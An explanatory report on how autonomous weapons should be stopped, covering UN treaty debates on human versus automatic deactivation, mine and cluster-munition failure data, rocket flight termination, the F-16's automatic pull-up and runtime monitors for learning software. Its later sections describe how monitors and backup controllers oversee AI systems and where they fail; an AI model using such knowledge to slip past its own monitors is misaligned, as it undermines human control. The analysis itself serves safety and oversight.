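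On this reading, the need for a human trigger depends on the mission. An air-defence system that fires at missiles for eight seconds may require no new judgement in that time, so nobody needs to be able to interrupt it. A munition that circles a town for an hour is different, because people can fill the streets below after launch. Norway's version is more defensible than a literal reading of Ireland's because it can accommodate Singapore's example. However, it is hard to apply to munitions that fly beyond radio range. If the situation at the target changes while a munition is out of contact, its users cannot do what Norway's wording requires. They could comply only by choosing missions that would need no reassessment, and they cannot always know in advance which missions those are.

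Pakistan supported Ireland and Norway by distinguishing care from capacity. Care is a standard of conduct, so a commander who acts diligently meets it "whatever the system was capable of doing". Capacity is the ability to act. A commander could satisfy a duty of care by checking thoroughly before launching a weapon that nobody can recall, but a duty to retain capacity could rule out the launch.

Pakistan also came closest of any government to saying that people must be the ones to deactivate a weapon. It objected to changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment" because a reader might conclude that a machine could control itself. Its delegate said that people limit a weapon's area and duration and "retain the ability to deactivate", and that no other actor would do these things. This is doubtful as a description of present weapons, because Finland described the weapon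 itself aborting an attack and the December draft accepts self-deactivation. Pakistan could reply that a person decided to install the mechanism, but it would then be counting self-deactivation as human control, as the governments on the other side of the argument do.

### Control before launch

Israel was the most explicit about placing human control before the launch. Its delegate said that people can exercise judgement through a system's design, its operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate it, without supervising the system continuously. Under this approach, a timer that someone sets in advance counts as a form of human judgement when it stops a munition hours later.

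The United Kingdom took a similar but more guarded position. Portugal had argued that control must be inherently human. The British delegate understood the concern but replied that human mechanisms of control are "only one facet" of the controls that may be needed to comply with the law, some of which apply to people and others to the equipment. The United Kingdom considered it critical to keep human judgement about what the law requires. Canada said that people could exercise control directly or indirectly, before or during an attack, depending on the circumstances. Denmark held that the use of an autonomous weapon always requires some human involvement, though not necessarily constant direct control, but it also called Ireland's proposal "particularly promising".

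Türkiye stated its interpretation for the record on 4 September, hours before the group adopted its report. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye understood the paragraph on changes to a weapon's parameters to permit autonomous functions, such as self-protection and navigation, within limits that a person had authorised beforehand. An automatic abort within those limits would presumably be permitted too. Türkiye added that the text did not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

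The statements by Finland, Norway, the United Kingdom, Canada, Denmark and Türkiye, all NATO members, suggest that allies disagree on a question NATO's principle leaves open. Norway wants people to be able to act on a new judgement during an attack if the law requires one, while Finland accepts the weapon aborting the attack itself once people no longer can.

China proposed new wording for the stop clause. Its delegate said that weapons differ in their capabilities and uses, and that some small ones deactivate automatically when they lose their connection. This is a self-trigger, with loss of the link as its limit. China suggested that, when states develop such weapons, "appropriate deactivation and self-destruction capabilities should be incorporated as needed". This would have weakened December's clause considerably, because "as needed" lets the developer decide whether a weapon requires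 any stop, and the proposal drops the condition that deactivation be timely.

### Is a means of stopping compulsory?

The governments in Geneva did not agree on whether a weapon must have a stop mechanism, or on who should trigger it.

Israel regarded the list of control measures as practical tools for particular circumstances and wanted its opening line to include "where appropriate". It said that the United States and South Korea shared this understanding. Canada did not consider the measures cumulative obligations, and Finland described them as examples. Bangladesh objected that such permissive wording could turn "essential safeguards into options". Pakistan wanted the list to be mandatory or, failing that, at least not optional. The chair's compromise was an opening line that, as Norway approvingly put it, made the measures neither mandatory nor optional, which leaves unclear whether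 designers must apply them.

The December draft included a limit on the number of attacks that a weapon may carry out autonomously. This would have dealt with restart authority, which the American texts leave open. The chair removed the limit, judging that the phrase "scale of operation" already covered it. Denmark welcomed the deletion, while Nigeria, Norway and others asked for the limit back. Norway explained that a weapon could be allowed a certain number of attacks "before some kind of reauthorization is required". A munition launcher with a limit of three attacks, for example, would stop by itself after the third, and only a person could let it continue. This combines an automatic trigger with a human restart. It would also work when the weapon has detected nothing wrong, because counting attacks requires no understanding of the situation.

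### The Red Cross

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to interpret the laws of war, wants binding rules on autonomous weapons. It told the Geneva meeting that the law requires people to be able to anticipate, direct and limit a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself.

The ICRC insisted that every autonomous weapon be subject to all the control measures, with details that vary from case to case. It described the measures as a minimum that states must not dilute. It also noted that the measures on limits and on deactivation contain the word "can", which it took to mean that users must be able to do these things but need not do them each time. This reading leans towards a human trigger, because it refers to what a *user* can do. Yet the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the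 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked governments to keep the measures in the July draft at their existing level of detail, and did not propose making either kind of trigger compulsory.

The rules that the ICRC itself proposes to add would instead make late stops less necessary. It wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and to restrict the rest to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Its working paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. An attack on the bus may be lawful at launch and unlawful by the time the munition arrives, so a person or a machine would have to call it off. A tank would still be a military objective when the munition arrived. The restriction would remove many of the cases in which a stop depends on new information, but not all, because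 civilians could still approach a tank.

### What the group adopted, and what happened in November

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) calls it a significant diplomatic breakthrough, but describes its definition of these weapons as a mixed success. The definition covers weapons and other technology "operating together" if they can jointly find, choose and attack a target, and kill, without a human operator stepping in.

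The definition depends on what a system can do, as the chair emphasised before its adoption. A weapon that can complete an attack by itself therefore remains an autonomous weapon under the text, even if its operator has an abort button or its manufacturer adds a human trigger.

Components "operating together" create a problem for any rule on deactivation. EJIL: Talk! describes a network in which one sensor spots a possible target, an analytical program confirms it and a weapon attacks, with different components filling these roles as circumstances change. What counts as the weapon system therefore changes too, and may be impossible to determine in advance. A rule that the system must be capable of deactivation does not specify what an operator should switch off. If the analytical program has misidentified a truck, deactivating the nearest munition achieves little, because the program can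 pass the same error to another munition.

The report has no legal force of its own. France reminded other delegations that the text was not a treaty and that the group had no mandate to negotiate one. Supporters of a treaty put their hopes in the convention's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva in November 2026. The ICRC had urged states to use the conference to begin negotiations in 2027.

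Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that diplomats at the conference could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". On 21 November states decided instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Its content is unclear and its legal status is unsettled.

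Under a consensus rule, any party can block wording it dislikes. Singapore and Finland resisted a requirement that people be able to intervene throughout an operation, and Pakistan resisted the suggestion that machines might control themselves. A compulsory human trigger and a compulsory automatic one would both face determined opposition, so if the new instrument has a stop clause, it will probably allow either type of trigger, much as the December draft did.

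### Opposite choices in one operation

None of these texts or proposals is legally binding:

| Text or proposal | Date | Binding? | Human trigger required? | Automatic trigger required? | Silent on the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's governability principle | 2021 | No, a policy commitment | No | No | Yes |
| UN group's rolling text | December 2025 | No, a provisional draft | No | No | No, it accepts either |
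| ICRC's position on the control measures | August and September 2026 | No | No, but it stresses what users can do | No | Partly |
| Ireland's proposal | September 2026 | No | Yes if read literally; on Norway's reading, only when the law calls for a new judgement | No | No |
| China's proposal | September 2026 | No | No | Only "as needed" | Partly |

Some freedom of choice is sensible, because a warship's missile defences and a munition circling a town should not have the same trigger for disengagement. But that freedom also lets two allies make opposite choices for the same kind of weapon and then use those weapons side by side.

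Suppose two NATO members send loitering munitions against the same radar site, and a ridge blocks both radio links. The first country's munitions deactivate themselves after thirty seconds without contact. The second country's munitions continue within the time and area their operators set, and destroy themselves at the end of the flight if they have not attacked. Nobody can recall them in the meantime, so they remain a danger to any ambulances that arrive at the site. Both designs comply with the December draft, and both are at least arguably consistent with NATO's principle.

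The commander of such an operation must know about the difference to plan around it. Otherwise the commander may assign too few munitions to the radar, or assume that a munition out of contact has stopped. An operator on exchange from the first country could easily make the second mistake, having trained on weapons that do stop when they lose contact. NATO's principle also does not settle whether one country's operator may stop another country's munition, or who may restart it.

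Allies could remove much of this risk by telling one another which trigger each weapon uses and what sets it off, without agreeing on a common trigger. NATO has promised a forum where members can consult and exchange good practice on autonomous systems. Türkiye insisted in Geneva that the UN report should not oblige anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data, but telling an ally that a munition deactivates after thirty seconds without a signal would not require sharing any of these. Allies would be reluctant mainly for security reasons, since an enemy who learned the same fact would know how long to jam the link to deactivate the munition.

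## Which weapons already stop themselves, and how well do they do it?

In 1907 states agreed that some sea mines must become harmless soon after their users lose control of them, and later treaties set similar conditions for land mines and cluster munitions. A munition that deactivates itself after thirty seconds without a signal follows the same principle. Torpedoes and space rockets also carry triggers that stop them automatically. The best-documented failures came from damaged parts or missing data, not from the decision to stop, which is very simple for these devices and usually much easier than judging whether an AI system is behaving as intended.

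### Sea mines and the one-hour rule

An automatic contact mine explodes when any ship touches it, whether enemy or neutral. After both sides used mines heavily in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, governments wanted rules to protect neutral trade, according to lagen.nu's *Hague Convention (VIII) on Submarine Mines, 1907*. The convention, published by the U.S. State Department, describes a complete ban as impossible at the time and instead requires automatic stops. An unanchored mine must become harmless "one hour at most" after the person who laid it ceases to control it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo must become harmless when it misses.

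All of these are self-triggers that deactivate the weapon. Their limits are a time, a place and the end of an attack, similar to those Directive 3000.09 requires for autonomous weapons today. The one-hour clock is also an early version of a lost-link timer, because it starts when human control ends.

For mines that stay anchored, the convention relies mostly on people. Users must do their utmost to make the mines harmless within a limited time and, as soon as military needs allow, must warn shipping about any they no longer watch.

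The convention had large loopholes. States without suitable mines only had to convert their stocks "as soon as possible", and the rules applied only if every state in the war was a party. According to the article *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, the rules have never strictly applied in any war since 1907, although they influenced customary law on sea mines. The convention is a good precedent for requiring an automatic stop, but it set no failure rate or test, so it is little help in judging how reliably such stops work.

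### How many live mines the law tolerates

*Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), part of the convention under which governments now discuss autonomous weapons, sets numerical limits on mine failures. Its strictest rules cover anti-personnel mines that aircraft, artillery or rockets scatter from a distance. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one activated mine in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

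The protocol does not set a maximum failure rate for the backup, but its other limits imply one. Suppose an army scatters 10,000 mines and all of them activate. Up to 1,000 may survive the first 30 days, and no more than 10 may still work on day 120. If none of the survivors self-destructs late, the backup must deactivate at least 990 of the 1,000, so it can fail on at most 1% of them. If a better self-destruct mechanism leaves only 2% of the mines intact, the backup may fail on up to 5% of those.

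Whether the two devices fail independently matters a great deal. If a hard landing breaks both in 20 of the 10,000 mines, those 20 alone exceed the limit of 10, however well the backup works in the other mines.

Self-deactivation, as the protocol defines it, makes such shared failures less likely. The mine becomes inoperable because an essential component, such as a battery, irreversibly runs out. Damage can stop a self-destruct mechanism from keeping time or firing its detonator, but the battery will go flat even if the timer is broken.

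Under the protocol, hand-laid anti-personnel mines need neither device if they lie inside a marked and fenced area that soldiers monitor, and if those soldiers clear the mines before leaving. Scattered anti-personnel mines have no such exemption, and they often land where the army that fired them has nobody to keep watch. The protocol therefore requires mines to disable themselves roughly where it is impractical for people to monitor and clear them.

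The human arrangement also has a weakness. If enemy action drives the soldiers out, the protocol excuses them from fencing and clearing the mines for as long as they cannot comply, and the mines stay live. The force that takes over the area should maintain the protections, but only as far as feasible.

The figures are less strict than they look. They apply to design and construction, and do not require anyone to measure how the mines perform in the field. They also cover only activated mines, so a mine that lands without activating is left out, although it still contains explosive. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, a self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism with a backup is required only "to the extent feasible".

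### Self-destruction in the cluster munitions treaty

A cluster munition opens in the air and releases many small explosives, called submunitions or bomblets. Those that fail to explode can kill people years later. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) describes how some governments wanted a planned treaty to permit bomblets that had self-destruct mechanisms or a failure rate below a fixed limit, such as 1%.

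The negotiators did not accept either proposal. Under the treaty, which appears in the ICRC's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008), a weapon with explosive submunitions that is not purely for air defence escapes the ban only if it meets five conditions:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
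- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The last two conditions repeat the pairing in the mine rules but don't set a percentage. The limit on the number of submunitions reduces the harm when the devices fail. If a tenth of submunitions fail, a weapon with nine leaves about one on the ground, while a rocket launcher with a full load of 7,728 bomblets leaves more than 770.

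A submunition that finds and attacks its own target is arguably a small autonomous weapon. A binding treaty therefore already requires two self-triggers for this one class of autonomous weapon, which goes further than any text from the current UN talks.

### The M85 in trials and in Lebanon

The argument over self-destruction was largely about the M85, an Israeli bomblet that governments widely regarded as the best available. It weighs just under 300 grams, and an artillery shell carries 49 of them. Its main fuze should set it off on impact. If that fails, a slow-burning delay, which ignites while the bomblet is still in the air, should set it off a few seconds after landing. An M85 that remains unexploded on the ground has therefore failed to stop itself.

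Most references put the M85's failure rate below 1%, and British commanders who used it in Iraq in 2003 assumed 0.74%. In a large Norwegian trial in 2006, the rate was 1.11%.

Israel fired M85s into southern Lebanon that same year but did not release data on where or how many, so King and colleagues worked backwards from what was on the ground. A clearance team searched sites on and below the surface and counted the unexploded bomblets, or duds. The researchers added duds that Lebanese soldiers had already removed, provided they could establish the exact positions. They then worked out how many shells had opened over each site from the empty casings and other shell parts nearby, and multiplied by 49. Three sites gave firm results:

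| Where | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian trial | 9,408 | 104 | 1.11% |
| Lebanon, near Aytarun (first site) | 196 at most | 19 at least | At least 9.6% |
| Lebanon, near Aytarun (second site) | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Lebanon, Bafliyah | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

Across the Lebanese sites, 42 of 392 bomblets (10.7%) were duds. This rate excludes shells that did not open properly, since the study was about the bomblets. Counting those shells would raise the rate at Bafliyah from 12.2% to 25%.

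The three results call for caution because they rest on only eight shells. Clearance organisations also knew about the sites because someone had reported duds there, so the sample could not include a site without any. King and colleagues did not present 10% as an average for the war. At another site, the Mines Advisory Group estimated a rate of 1.5–3% after a brief job, though it expected a full search to find more duds. Another reason for caution is that Norway, which had launched the treaty negotiations, paid for the study.

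Even so, the gap is too large for the sampling to explain. At a 1% failure rate, 392 bomblets should leave about four duds. A single shell at Bafliyah left at least six. At that rate, if bomblets fail independently, this would happen with about one shell in 100,000.

### Why the trial was misleading

The Norwegian trial hardly tested the self-destruct mechanism. The bomblets landed on hard gravel, where the impact fuze nearly always worked, so the backup was needed only 35 times. It worked in 26 of those cases (74%). King and colleagues calculated that the failure rate would have been 1.38% without any self-destruct mechanism, instead of 1.11%. The low failure rate was mostly due to the impact fuze, although governments were citing figures like it as evidence for self-destruct mechanisms.

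The backup also relies on some of the same parts as the impact fuze. It works only if the bomblet has fully armed, and King and colleagues count at least 20 things that can go wrong before that point. Both mechanisms fire the same detonator, so a faulty detonator makes both fail.

About half of the duds from normally opened shells in Lebanon had fully armed, which means that both fuzes had failed. The other half never finished arming, so the backup fuze had no chance to work. In the Norwegian trial, only nine of the 104 duds had fully armed. Combined with the overall failure rates, these figures suggest that both fuzes failed on about 5% of all bomblets at the Lebanese sites, against 0.1% in the trial.

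The reason the M85 did so much worse in Lebanon is less clear. The ground there was mostly hard and lightly planted, the ammunition was fairly new, and the gun crews were under little stress. A stronger firing charge may have contributed, because it makes the shell spin faster, which can damage the bomblets. In Norway, the failure rate rose to 1.47% with the strongest charge the Norwegian guns could fire, and some Israeli guns can fire a stronger one. But the rate would have to rise very steeply to get from 1.47% to 10%, so there were probably other causes too.

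Counting rules can make a weapon look better still. Some sources gave the M85 a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06%, which leaves out unarmed duds. Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organisation that clears mines, gives the example of 5,000 bomblets that leave 350 duds, a failure rate of 7%. If only 35 of those duds are armed, the "dangerous" rate is 0.7%. Unarmed duds can still kill, because rough handling can finish the arming sequence and set them off.

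A failed self-destruct mechanism can also make a dud more dangerous to remove. An M85 dud has two ways to explode. Clearance workers often push the mechanism of a simpler bomblet back to the unarmed position, but they cannot do this with an M85 once it has armed.

These findings became topical again when Lithuania withdrew from the cluster munitions treaty. In *Notice of Re-Release* (2025), Norwegian People's Aid, a committed opponent of these weapons, rejected claims that better self-destruct mechanisms now minimise the humanitarian problem, and argued that no newer cluster munition meaningfully changes the M85 results. But the M85s in Lebanon dated from 1990 and had mechanical fuzes, so their 10% failure rate is weak evidence about a modern electronic timer. The lesson about testing applies more widely. To find out whether a backup works, engineers have to make the main device fail often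 enough to get meaningful results.

### Torpedoes that turn back

A torpedo that runs in a circle can sink the vessel that fired it. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* lists two American submarines lost this way in 1944, *Tullibee* in March and *Tang* in October. According to a U.S. Navy damage report, *Tang*'s torpedo struck the hull beside the after torpedo room. The Navy never completely fixed the same fault in the Mark 14, its most notorious wartime torpedo, although no American submarine is known to have been sunk by a Mark 14.

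Like many later missiles, a torpedo launched from a submarine in 1944 could not be aborted by its crew, so only a device on the torpedo itself could have stopped it. The usual safeguard on later torpedoes compares the torpedo's heading with the launch direction and shuts it down if it turns too far back. It is unclear whether the losses of *Tang* and *Tullibee* led directly to this safeguard, but it is meant to prevent that kind of accident.

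The device uses the torpedo's heading as a proxy for whether it is about to hit its own side, so it does not need to recognise a friendly submarine. This causes an occasional false stop, for example when a homing torpedo turns back after a real target, but losing a torpedo is much less serious than losing a crew. The device needs its own way of measuring direction, because if a faulty gyroscope is steering the torpedo in a circle, a safeguard that reads the same gyroscope may not detect the fault.

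### Rockets: from a safety officer to an onboard computer

Space rockets have moved from having a person end a failing flight to having an automatic system do it. In the older system, radars track the rocket, and computers continually predict where the pieces would fall if it broke up. The U.S. Army's *White Sands Flight Safety Officials Play Role in Space Milestone* describes how a safety officer on the ground uses that prediction to decide whether and when to end the flight. A radio command then destroys the rocket or cuts its engines.

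Radio and radar need a clear line of sight to the rocket, so a launch range has to maintain tracking stations and transmitters along the flight path, some in remote places. The expense was a major reason American ranges adopted systems that operate entirely on board the rocket.

With an autonomous system, safety staff work out the limits before launch and load them into a computer on the rocket. During the flight, the computer takes the rocket's position and speed from navigation sensors, checks them against the limits and issues the destruct command if the rocket breaks one. Because this computer is separate from the one that steers the rocket, it is a supervisory trigger. People still decide which areas to protect, but they do so before launch, when they have time to check the decision.

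The US Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required these systems to have a predicted reliability of 0.999 at the 95% confidence level. This meant the analysis had to give 95% confidence that a system would fail no more than once in 1,000 uses. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3,000 tests in a row without a failure, because a system that fails once in 1,000 uses on average has about a 5% chance of passing that many.

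Nobody can destroy that many rockets, so the rule required a statistical model based on the reliability of the components. The model had to include the effects of storage, transport, handling and maintenance, which common cluster munition trials leave out. Such a model can be wrong, and two well-known flights show how a stop can fail at points other than the decision to stop.

### Two rockets, two kinds of error

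Safety officials unnecessarily stopped the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron, which launched from New Zealand in May 2017. Four minutes after launch, at an altitude of 224 kilometres, ground equipment temporarily lost contact with the rocket, and the officials terminated the flight under their standard procedures, SpaceNews reported. The rocket was on course and working properly. According to socalTECH's *Rocket Lab Blames Flight Failure On Contractor* (2017), a contractor had failed to switch on a function that corrects errors in the incoming data. The Los Angeles Times' *Ground equipment problem marred Rocket Lab test flight in May, review says* (2017) quotes Rocket Lab's chief executive, Peter Beck, blaming "an incorrect tick box".

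Officials ended this flight, but they acted much as a timer would. Rocket Lab called the cause a "data loss time out", and the officials followed their procedure when the data stopped. The procedure is reasonable, because a rocket that nobody can track might be heading for a town. Still, the officials' presence did not save the flight, even though Rocket Lab's own equipment had recorded data showing that the rocket was on course. An onboard system would not have needed the ground link, but its designers would have had to decide what it should do if its own navigation data failed.

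On Starship's first full flight, in April 2023, an automatic destruct system nearly failed to stop the rocket. The Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses American launches, wrote in a letter to the manufacturer, SpaceX, that the rocket left its expected path, the onboard safety system issued a destruct command, and the rocket broke up "after an unexpected delay" (FAA, 2023). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the system took nearly a minute to destroy the rocket.

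Fortune (2023) described this as a delay in the destruct command. According to the letter, however, the computer detected the problem and issued the command, and the delay came from a fault in carrying it out. A human safety officer who sent the same command to the same explosives would presumably have faced the same delay.

The FAA (2023) closed its investigation with a list of 63 corrective actions for SpaceX, including more analysis and testing of the automatic safety system. SpaceNews reported that SpaceX said it had improved the system's reliability. Neither error was a matter of poor judgement, since the information was missing on Electron and the mechanism was slow on Starship. Two flights are also too few to tell whether people or computers make more mistakes.

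### How close this comes to judging an AI system

Each of these automatic triggers depends on something physical that engineers can measure or build into a part, such as elapsed time, battery charge, heading or position. A simple device can also detect some failures of military AI, such as a loitering munition leaving its area, exceeding its time limit or making more attacks than its commander allowed. The experience with mines and rockets applies almost directly to these failures, and so does the lesson from the M85 about backups that share parts with the main device.

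Such limits do not help when a munition misidentifies a civilian truck as a military one, because the munition may still be within all of them. To stop it, a monitor would have to correctly identify the truck as civilian, which the munition's own software has just failed to do. A torpedo that has turned back can be detected from its heading, but no measurement reveals a misidentified target as simply. A monitor might look for indirect signs of error, such as an image unlike any in the software's training data.

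Rocket engineers can also check their limits before launch, because they know where the towns are and can calculate how debris falls. Nobody can define a similar limit that covers all the wrong recommendations targeting software might make, and the task is even harder if the software keeps learning in service.

The consequences of an error also differ. Destroying a stray rocket early usually does the least harm, and a false stop loses one launch, so a range can be much stricter than a warship under missile attack.

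Rocket engineering is most useful for the last step in stopping a weapon, which is carrying out the order. Whether a person or a machine gives that order, engineers can specify how reliably and quickly the mechanism must respond, and can test it under realistic conditions. But a switch with a reliability of 0.999 would not make it any easier to detect that the weapon had misidentified a truck.

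## How does an automatic trigger work, and when does it err?

An automatic trigger stops the system when a measurement crosses a set limit. The measurement may be as simple as the time since launch, or as complicated as a statistical score for how much a camera image differs from the images the software learned from. A clock is seldom wrong but detects only one kind of fault. An image score can respond to many kinds, including some that nobody listed in advance, but it raises far more false alarms.

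### Limits on time, area and number of attacks

In the simplest design, a person sets a few limits before launch, and the weapon's computer keeps checking that the weapon is within them. The limits might be twenty minutes, a square on the map and, for a drone with several missiles, two attacks.

An area limit has to take effect before the weapon reaches the edge. Suppose a munition flies at 50 metres per second, needs four seconds to turn, and its position estimate may be off by up to 100 metres. It must start turning 300 metres before the boundary to be sure of staying inside. In a square two kilometres across, that margin takes away about half the usable area. A commander can use more of the area by reducing the margin, but some munitions will then stray outside.

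The effect of a limit on attacks depends on what counts as an attack. If aborted runs count, a drone limited to two attacks can reach its limit without firing, by aborting twice because of civilians. If they don't count, a faulty drone can start and abort any number of runs at the wrong truck without reaching the limit.

An automatic trigger rarely makes an arithmetic error. It is more likely to err because someone entered the wrong limit. If someone types 200 minutes instead of 20, the clock will enforce the 200-minute limit.

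### Stopping when a signal stops

A trigger can also act on the absence of a signal. The operator's station sends the drone a short message, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals, and each message restarts a countdown on board. If the countdown reaches zero, the drone stops, whether the cause is a broken antenna, a crashed ground computer or enemy jamming. Nobody has to send a stop command over a link that may have failed.

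Computers use the same idea internally. The main program must keep resetting a separate "watchdog" timer. If the program freezes, the timer runs out and restarts the program or shuts it down. But a heartbeat shows only that something is running, so a targeting program can keep resetting its watchdog on time while repeatedly misidentifying trucks.

The length of the countdown sets the balance between false and missed stops. Suppose the station sends one message a second and 1% of messages get lost at random. A drone that stops after three misses in a row will stop needlessly about once in 28 ten-hour flights. Waiting for five misses cuts that to about once in 280,000 flights and delays a necessary stop by only two seconds. Real losses are not always random, because a ridge can block every message for a minute. A drone working in hills therefore needs a countdown longer than its ordinary gaps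 in contact, and a drone that has really lost its operator will carry on until that countdown ends.

A drone's lost-link behaviour is what it does after losing contact with its operators. Designers usually program it as a sequence. The drone may hold its course briefly, climb or turn back to regain the signal, circle at a set point, and then fly home by a preset route or land. On an armed drone, the sequence must also cover an attack in progress. The plan can go out of date during the flight, for instance if fighting reaches the home airfield, so operators need to revise it while they still have contact.

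### Handing over to a simpler controller

The Pentagon's safety guide describes a monitor that checks a complex function and hands control to a predictable one. Engineers call this kind of design *runtime assurance*. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) calls the complex function the high-performance controller and its simple backup the safe controller. Engineers first proposed this arrangement for trying out new controllers on safety-critical equipment, and have since used learning software as the high-performance controller.

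The argument for adding a monitor and a backup to a learning system is that testing has limits. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that good design, testing or formal verification alone cannot guarantee that such a system will meet only situations its makers anticipated. Engineers can concentrate their strictest checks on the monitor and the backup, which are simpler than the learning system.

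The monitor must switch to the backup while the backup can still recover the system, so a weak backup forces earlier switches and more interruptions. The monitor may also switch back. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), it returns control to the high-performance controller once the system is safe and stable. In a weapon, this would give a program the authority to restart it, and a faulty weapon could alternate between malfunctioning and recovering without anyone noticing.

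### The F-16's automatic pull-up

Since 2014, the US Air Force has flown F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a form of runtime assurance in which the pilot is the complex controller. The system takes over when an undamaged aircraft is about to hit the ground because its pilot has passed out, become disoriented or focused too hard on a target.

Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, set out how it works:

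1. It locates the aircraft over a digital terrain map.
2. It projects the aircraft's path ahead.
3. It builds a profile of the nearby terrain from the map.
4. It compares the path with the profile.
5. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed.

Earlier systems only warned the pilot, and they gave so many needless warnings that pilots turned them off. A Pentagon analysis in 2005–06 found that the systems had not reduced the rate of these crashes. A warning is also useless to an unconscious pilot. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025), a pilot who blacks out under high g-forces is incapacitated for 12 seconds on average and needs another 15 to recover.

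An automatic pull-up that came too early would have annoyed pilots. To find out what was too early, test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up by hand when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had acted sooner or later than they intended. The engineers concluded that the system should act no more than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a hard pull-up would just clear the ground. That margin has to cover any errors in the map, the sensors and the model of how the aircraft climbs. Previous efforts had used height above the ground instead of time, but a height that is safe in level flight may be too low to recover from a steep dive.

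Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, list the system's design rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the mission, avoid collision. Preventing crashes comes last, even though it is the system's purpose. The designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crash in the historical record, accepting that the system would miss a few. The order of the rules is sensible because pilots can switch the system off, and they might have done so if it kept interrupting ordinary flying, even if it prevented every crash. When Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, the main reason the pilots gave for trusting the system was that it avoided false alarms.

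*Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) defines a needless activation without relying on a pilot's opinion. Among other conditions, a justified recovery must push at least one control to its maximum before the aircraft's closest approach to the ground, because if a gentler recovery was enough, the system could have activated later.

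Pilots insisted on having the final say, so the test team at first let them override the system at any time. But Mark Skoog of the test programme, quoted by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, said an aircraft could lose hundreds of feet of altitude if the pilot overrode the recovery for just 0.3 seconds. To keep pilots from making a recovery fail, the team locked them out of roll and yaw (swinging the nose sideways) while it was under way, but let them pull up harder. Pilots could still cancel the whole recovery with a switch on the control stick or by pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force.

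Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of the company's Israeli branch gave these totals as a minimum when she announced in December 2026 that Israel would install the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). In 2022, the US Air Force had already reported 12 F-16s saved, so the true figure may now be higher.

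The Air Force also counted three F-22s, though deciding whether an activation was a save takes judgement. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) reports that the Air Force Safety Center regards all three activations as saves, while the Lockheed Martin division that helped to develop the software considers only one definite. Nobody can rerun a flight to see whether the pilot would have pulled up in time. The totals are good evidence that the system saves lives, but they do not give its error rates because they leave out both needless activations and the crashes it failed to prevent.

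The US Navy went without such a system for longer. Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025) reports that the Navy has acknowledged the technology could have prevented several fatal crashes over two decades. The version for older F/A-18 Hornets warns the pilot first and takes over only if the pilot misses every warning. NAVAIR's *Test squadrons prove ATAWS ready for legacy Hornet pilots* (2025) reports that the squadrons used 16 of 64 test flights to look for needless warnings and recoveries.

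### Recognising unfamiliar situations

Software that interprets images has no equivalent of Auto GCAS's terrain map to check its results against, so researchers look for indirect signs of a mistake. One common method, *out-of-distribution detection*, checks whether new data resemble the data the software learned from.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, combined three monitors for software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

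- A rule-based monitor takes the aircraft's position and angle from other sensors and checks that they fall within the approach the software was designed for, for example with no more than 10 degrees of roll.
- An image monitor measures brightness, colour saturation and two indicators of detail, and rejects images with values that were very rare in training.
- A model monitor compares values inside the neural network with the ranges it produced when it found runways correctly.

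The researchers prepared 2,212 synthetic test images and degraded them with fog, blur, noise and other defects. Adding fog to an image does not change the aircraft's position, so the rule-based monitor cannot detect it. The image monitor can, because it flags unfamiliar images, but Dario and colleagues point out that a model may handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on an ordinary one. The model monitor checks for signs of the error itself, but engineers cannot easily explain what its internal values mean for safety.

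The image monitor is bound to raise false alarms. If its designers reject the most extreme 1% of normal values on each of the four measurements, up to 4% of normal images will fail. At one image a second, the monitor could reject up to 144 normal images an hour, so a single rejection is a poor reason to stop an aircraft.

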